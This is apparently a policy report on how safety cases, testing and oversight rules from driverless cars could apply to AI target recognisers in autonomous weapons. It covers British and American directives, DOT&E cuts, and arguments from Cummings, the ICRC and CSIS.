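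Engineers can reduce the work by running the old and new versions on the same recordings. If the two versions give the same answer on all of about 3,000 independent recordings of ordinary civilian traffic, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the versions disagree on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such recordings. If earlier tests showed with 95 per cent confidence that the old version's false-target rate was below 0.1 per cent, combining the two results gives at least 90 per cent confidence that the new version's rate is below 0.2 per cent.

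Nobody has to identify each vehicle for this comparison if the traffic is almost entirely civilian, so a military can use recordings that would be too expensive to label. Any disagreement between the versions needs investigation, because the update may have corrected an old error or created a new one. Complete agreement is limited evidence, since both versions may make the same mistakes in scenes the recordings do not include.

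## Who would judge the evidence, and do military rules ask for it?

No single test can show that a driverless car is safe, so developers combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that others can check. American policy on autonomous weapons requires realistic tests and approval by senior officials, but it does not require a safety case or set a maximum error rate. The Pentagon office that reviews operational tests has also lost about half its staff.

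### How a safety case works

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) set out the method in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, written for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). A safety case has four ingredients:

- A *claim* is a statement about the system, such as "the recogniser mistakes fewer than 1 in 5,000 civilian vehicles for tanks".
- *Evidence* consists of facts, such as the results of test flights.
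- An *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.
- A *defeater* is a recorded reason to doubt the claim or the reasoning.

A claim such as "the weapon is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so engineers break it down into smaller claims that evidence can support. Bloomfield and colleagues allow five kinds of step for doing this. Each step is valid only if a further claim, called a *side claim*, is true. The examples here apply the steps to a target recogniser.

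| Step | Example | Side claim |
|---|---|---|
| Make a claim precise | "Adequately safe" becomes "at most one strike on a civilian vehicle per 100 missions" | This limit is acceptable |
| Divide a claim | Separate claims cover tractors, harvesters and buses | The list is complete |
| Substitute one object for another | Flights with the sensor on an aircraft stand in for releases of the weapon | The sensor works the same way in both |
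| Calculate | About 15,000 error-free trials support a rate below 1 in 5,000 | The trials are independent |
| Bring in evidence | The test log contains no false targets | The log includes every error |

Engineers can easily overlook side claims unless they write them down. For example, the StormBreaker failures involving a cover that comes off in flight are a reason to doubt the side claim in the third row.

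Defeaters come in two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a flight on which the recogniser labelled a harvester as a tank. An *undercutting* defeater weakens the support for the claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, if all the test flights took place in June, they provide little evidence of how the recogniser performs in low winter sun. The developer can answer either kind with new evidence or a design change, or narrow the claim, perhaps so that the weapon is approved only for summer.

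Developers tend to look for evidence that supports their system. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case, which tries to refute the developers' claim. For a weapon, a separate team with access to the same test data could write the counter-case.

### UL 4600 and Waymo's approach

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, including driverless cars. The standards organisation UL published the first edition in 2020, and Koopman led the drafting. The standard contains long lists of topics for a safety case to address, so that developers will find topics they had never thought about, such as emergency vehicles at a crash site. It requires an independent assessment but does not set a pass mark or a minimum number of test miles.

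The standard also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim still holds after release. Suppose a safety case depends on the car detecting pedestrians at least 40 metres away. If road data show that it often detects them only at 25 metres, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

This idea could be especially useful for weapons, because a strike often destroys the evidence of a mistake. If a safety case assumes that no more than 2 per cent of civilian vehicles will be under trees, reconnaissance aircraft can check that figure before the weapon attacks anything. A rise to 20 per cent would be a warning that the test results no longer apply.

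Waymo described its own method in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023). The top claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Below it, the company separates hazards into three layers:

- *Architectural* hazards come from the car's hardware and software, such as a brake that fails.
- *Behavioural* hazards come from how the car drives, such as pulling out too close to a cyclist.
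- *In-service operational* hazards arise from running the service, such as a passenger who opens a door into traffic.

Different kinds of evidence suit different layers, and Waymo expects confidence to change as road data accumulate. The company has published its method but not the complete safety case with all its evidence, so outsiders can examine the reasoning but cannot check every step.

### Why a good average is not enough

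Koopman has criticised two common shortcuts in safety arguments. One treats a small fleet's miles without a fatal crash as proof of safety. The other treats a car as safe enough once it is safer than the average human driver, a standard he disputes in the book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022).

An improvement in the average can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. In an invented example, human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, including 18 pedestrians, and automated cars would kill 80, including 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by a fifth, but more pedestrians would die, and they don't get the benefit of riding in the cars.

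Koopman also objects that a good average does not excuse negligent driving. A person who runs a red light and kills someone cannot use 20 years without a crash as a defense. Similarly, regulators order recalls for specific defects in cars with good overall records.

Both objections apply to weapons. A recogniser might strike fewer civilians than soldiers do and still put one group, such as families fleeing in loaded vans, in much greater danger. The law of war applies to each attack separately, so a low average error rate does not entitle a commander to attack when there is good reason to think the target is a bus. A safety case therefore needs claims about particular groups and situations as well as about the average.

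### A short safety case for a target recogniser

The munition in the earlier example searches farmland for armoured vehicles and is limited to one strike on a civilian vehicle per 100 missions, or a false-target rate of 1 in 5,000. Its safety case might rest on five claims.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In the test scenes, the recogniser mistakes fewer than 1 in 5,000 civilian vehicles for tanks | About 15,000 independent trials without an error | Images from one flight resemble each other |
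| **2. The test scenes match what the munition will meet in war, including anything the enemy arranges (hardest to support)** | Recordings from the region, intelligence on camouflage, red-team trials | The enemy can change the scenes after the tests |
| 3. The munition does not attack outside its approved area and conditions | Tests of its map, clock and visibility check | The map may be out of date |
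| 4. Software updates do not make false targets more common | Old and new versions compared on the same recordings | Both versions may share an error |
| 5. The military will notice if false targets become too common | Images sent before impact, visits to strike sites | Jamming may block the images, and sites may be out of reach |

The second claim is the hardest to support because it concerns what an enemy will choose to do. Another 15,000 trials would strengthen the first claim but not the second.

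A weak claim limits confidence in the whole case. If reviewers are 95 per cent sure of each of the five claims, the chance that at least one is false is at most 25 per cent, so they can be at least 75 per cent sure that all five are true. If they are only 60 per cent sure of the second claim, that minimum drops to 40 per cent. Even if they were certain of the other four, they could be no more than 60 per cent sure that all five are true.

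Real reviewers would rarely have such neat numbers. Bloomfield and colleagues call calculating confidence "very much a research topic" and expect reviewers will often judge in words whether the remaining doubts matter.

The developer can make the second claim easier to support by saying that the test results apply only when no more than 2 per cent of civilian vehicles are under trees and no new camouflage has appeared. But a commander would then have to check both conditions before each mission. If the commander has no recent reconnaissance, the safety case does not support using the weapon, however good its test results are.

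### Safety cases in defence

British defence has used safety cases for decades. Its Defence Standard 00-56 requires contractors to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The Dstl templates adapt this approach to machine learning. They cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a sensor that uses machine learning, and changes to the system over time.

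The monitor template has three "guards", which check the surroundings, the system's health and its behaviour. In a weapon, the first might detect fog, the second a damaged camera, and the third a label that changes from "tank" to "truck" and back within a second. Any of them could prevent the weapon from firing.

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote the templates with British regulations in mind, including some defence requirements, and discussed them at workshops with the Ministry of Defence and with experts from the United States and Germany. The templates give engineers a structure for their reasoning, but the engineers still have to find the evidence on whether a particular weapon is safe.

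Joint Service Publication 936, dated November 2024, contains current British policy on military AI and sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight". The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development, compares this with the United States' requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and NATO's for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These phrases describe what people should do, and none specifies how often a recogniser may be wrong.

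*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) proposes a different kind of record. It argues that autonomous weapons are too varied to regulate as one class, because developers can add autonomous functions to almost any weapon, so assessors should examine each function, such as navigation or target identification.

They recommend a public international database that describes each function, its uses, the programming techniques behind it and its known risks. The developer of a particular system would keep a longer and probably secret version that also lists the system's components, the risks at each stage from design to deployment, and the people responsible.

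One example is a weapon that recognises people by face, posture or movement. Testers would have to ask whether it can detect that someone is wounded or surrendering, whether it takes account of the person's surroundings, and whether a disguise would defeat it.

The database lists risks and questions but doesn't require anyone to argue that the answers are good enough, so it is not a safety case. It could still supply many of the defeaters for one. It would also cover software that only recommends targets to people. Conn and colleagues warn that such software could increase civilian deaths, even though it may not count as an autonomous weapon.

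### What American policy requires

The testing rules in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, apply to weapons that select their own targets and to those that attack only targets an operator has selected. The Department of Defense requires:

- tests in realistic conditions, against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures"
- tests for unexpected behaviour
- proof that developers can quickly reprogram the software with new data
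- further tests after changes, to check that critical safety features still work
- monitoring to show when a change in the weapon or its surroundings calls for more testing

The directive defines failure more broadly than car standards do. It includes errors caused by jamming, decoys and other enemy action, whereas ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks. Testers still have to decide which countermeasures are "practicable", though zebra stripes on a truck clearly are, since they require only paint.

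Many weapons that select their own targets also need two reviews by three senior officials. Before formal development, the officials check that adequate test plans exist. Before the weapon enters service, they check that the tests assessed its performance under realistic conditions, that developers can correct unintended behaviour quickly, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The text does not specify how well the weapon has to perform.

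The senior review does not apply to weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, or to certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive sets no numerical limits itself, but it makes one senior official responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. For the AI parts, which would usually include the target recogniser, the directive calls for testable requirements based on the department's ethical principles and for separate guidance on test methods.

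Some of that guidance now exists. A manual from December 2024, DoDM 5000.101, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and the 2025 guidebook discussed earlier covers tests during development. Testers can learn from such guidance how to gather evidence, but someone still has to decide what error rate is acceptable for a particular weapon.

### How the rules compare with those for cars

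| Question | Autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| What conditions must tests cover? | Realistic conditions, including an adapting enemy | Under the new UN rules, simulation, track and road tests; no enemy |
| Who approves the system? | Senior defence officials, for weapons that need the review | An approval authority in many countries; US federal law leaves carmakers to certify their own vehicles, though California requires permits for driverless operation |
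| Must the developer write a safety case? | The directive does not require one | Yes under the UN rules and UL 4600 |
| What happens after an update? | New tests, and a new senior review if the change is substantial | Procedures for managing changes; American regulators can order a recall |
| Who learns about errors in use? | The military collects data as its test office directs | American regulators receive crash reports and publish most of the data |
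| Is there a numerical error limit? | No, only "acceptable levels" | No; the UN rules refer to a competent human driver and "unreasonable risk" |

Neither set of rules has a numerical limit. This matters more for weapons because outsiders usually see neither the measured error rate nor a human benchmark.

A written safety case would help even if it stayed secret. The officials who approve a weapon could see which assumptions the test results depend on, and a later investigator could find out which assumption was wrong.

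### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that the directive was last updated in January 2023. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required a new version within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. Just Security reported that the update was still pending in late July. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, and a new version could change any of the provisions described above.

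The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Officials may publish them "where appropriate", so some could remain secret. The memorandum requires AI to be reliable and robust, and defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, even outside the intended operating conditions. This is a demanding standard for a target recogniser, but the memorandum again gives no number for it.

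The directive gives a central role to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, which approves test plans for major programmes, judges whether the tests were rigorous, and sets standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 government staff to 46, saying some of its work was redundant or not required by law.

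The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two thirds. The Senate committee's draft law, meanwhile, would add to the office's duties by making it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries. It would also write the senior review into law, so the department could no longer abolish the review by changing its own policy. The draft requires weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection, which would help investigators after a strike.

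The cuts leave DOT&E with fewer people to notice when 10,000 images come from only 20 flights, or when a test includes no tractors. They do not prove that any weapon has been inadequately tested. The military services run most of the tests, and DOT&E's difficulty in getting enough data has other causes too, such as a shortage of test ranges.

**Autonomous Warfare Command.** Hegseth announced a new command in September 2026 to spread autonomous weapons through the American forces. The stated reason was that the existing system for buying weapons cannot keep up with the pace of war, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin work by 1 October 2027. Its planners are asking Congress for powers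 to buy equipment, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

The planners intend to judge the command by how fast it gets a working solution to troops with a problem, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They also wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", but an organisation that measures itself by speed has a reason to keep tests short and would be a poor sole judge of whether the evidence is sufficient.

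The directive's testing rules apply however the military buys a weapon, so they would cover the new command. But the 2023 version assigns testing mainly to the military services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment. Other combatant commands have duties concerning the use of weapons. If the new command is to develop or buy weapons, the directive should state who tests them and who checks the results.

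### Certification, prohibition or delay?

Cummings argued in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that debates about autonomous weapons put too much faith in human control at the moment of use. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One government investigation counted 130 human errors behind the attack. People were in control throughout, but they had little time and incomplete information.

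Cummings would require "meaningful human certification" in two layers. People would first certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. Objective tests would then have to show that the weapon recognises such targets, and responds to unexpected events, better than people do in similar circumstances. Cummings thought cruise missiles aimed at fixed, well-mapped buildings already met this standard, but weapons that rely on machine learning to find moving targets did not. Militaries would be obliged to use such weapons if they ever met it.

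That judgement of machine vision dates from 2019, when Cummings also described driverless cars as deeply flawed at identifying objects. Waymo's later record shows that machines can do much better than that description suggested, at least on public roads, but not that a target recogniser would pass the same test in combat.

Testers could carry out part of the test by showing soldiers and a recogniser the same 3,000 vehicles under the same time pressure. If the soldiers labelled 30 civilian vehicles as targets and the recogniser labelled 10, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference, provided the results were independent.

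The best reply to Cummings is that certification shows only who did better in the scenes that testers chose, and the enemy may have created new ones since. A soldier who has never seen a bus with mattresses on its roof may still understand what it is, while a recogniser may not. Human control at the moment of use is valuable in the situations that the tests missed, although the 1994 attack shows that it can fail there too. This is a reason to require both certification and human control.

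The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that some weapons should be illegal whatever their test results. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons only within limits, for example on the kind of target, the area and duration of use, and the presence of civilians.

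The case against targeting people is partly practical. A tank is a military object because of what it is, but a person's status can change in a moment. A soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands is no longer a lawful target, and a wounded soldier may be unable to give any signal. Testers cannot list every way a person might surrender.

The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds that software and sensors should not determine whether a person dies. Better tests cannot answer this objection, because it would apply even to a recogniser that never made a mistake.

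The strongest reply is that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths if such weapons turned out to make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Artillery already kills people whom the gunner never sees, and a more selective weapon might spare some of them. This is a serious objection to the practical argument, but it depends on evidence that nobody has published. It does not refute the ethical argument, though following that argument might mean that more civilians die.

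The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons is different because test evidence is directly relevant to it. In the earlier example, moving forces into wooded villages raised a recogniser's false-target rate from 0.3 to 10 per cent. A commander who cannot tell which rate will apply can hardly predict the weapon's effects. Tighter limits on where the weapon operates might solve this.

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the American directive an inadequate response to the weapons' ethical, legal and security risks.

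The RAND researchers Kalra and Groves argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that waiting for nearly perfect automated cars could lead to hundreds of thousands more deaths over several decades than introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers. The military version of this argument usually concerns soldiers' lives and the risk of losing a war. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the American research institute CSIS, contends that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already using autonomous weapons in Ukraine and learning from every attack. It also argues that robots should replace people in the most dangerous places.

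But Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars were already safer than human drivers. Without that assumption, nobody can tell whether delay increases or reduces deaths. If a weapon flew 1,000 missions and examined 50 civilian vehicles on each, it would label about 5 of the vehicles as targets at a false-target rate of 0.01 per cent, and about 500 at 1 per cent. Under the assumptions used earlier, 20 test flights with no false targets would be too few to rule out the higher rate. The people at risk are also different, since early use may protect soldiers but endanger civilians.

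Careful testing need not delay approval indefinitely. On the same assumptions, the 15,000 independent trials in the safety case would take about 1,500 flights. Ten aircraft, each making two flights a day, could complete them in 11 weeks. That would cover only one season, so the results might support approval for use in summer but not in winter.

CSIS proposes experiments in military training and exercises, and systematic evaluation of how the software behaves and where it fails. Flying a recogniser in shadow mode would fit this plan. CSIS also wants the directive to cover software that chooses targets and assigns them to many drones at once. The testing rules would then cover an important source of error, because one wrong label in shared software could send several drones to the same bus.
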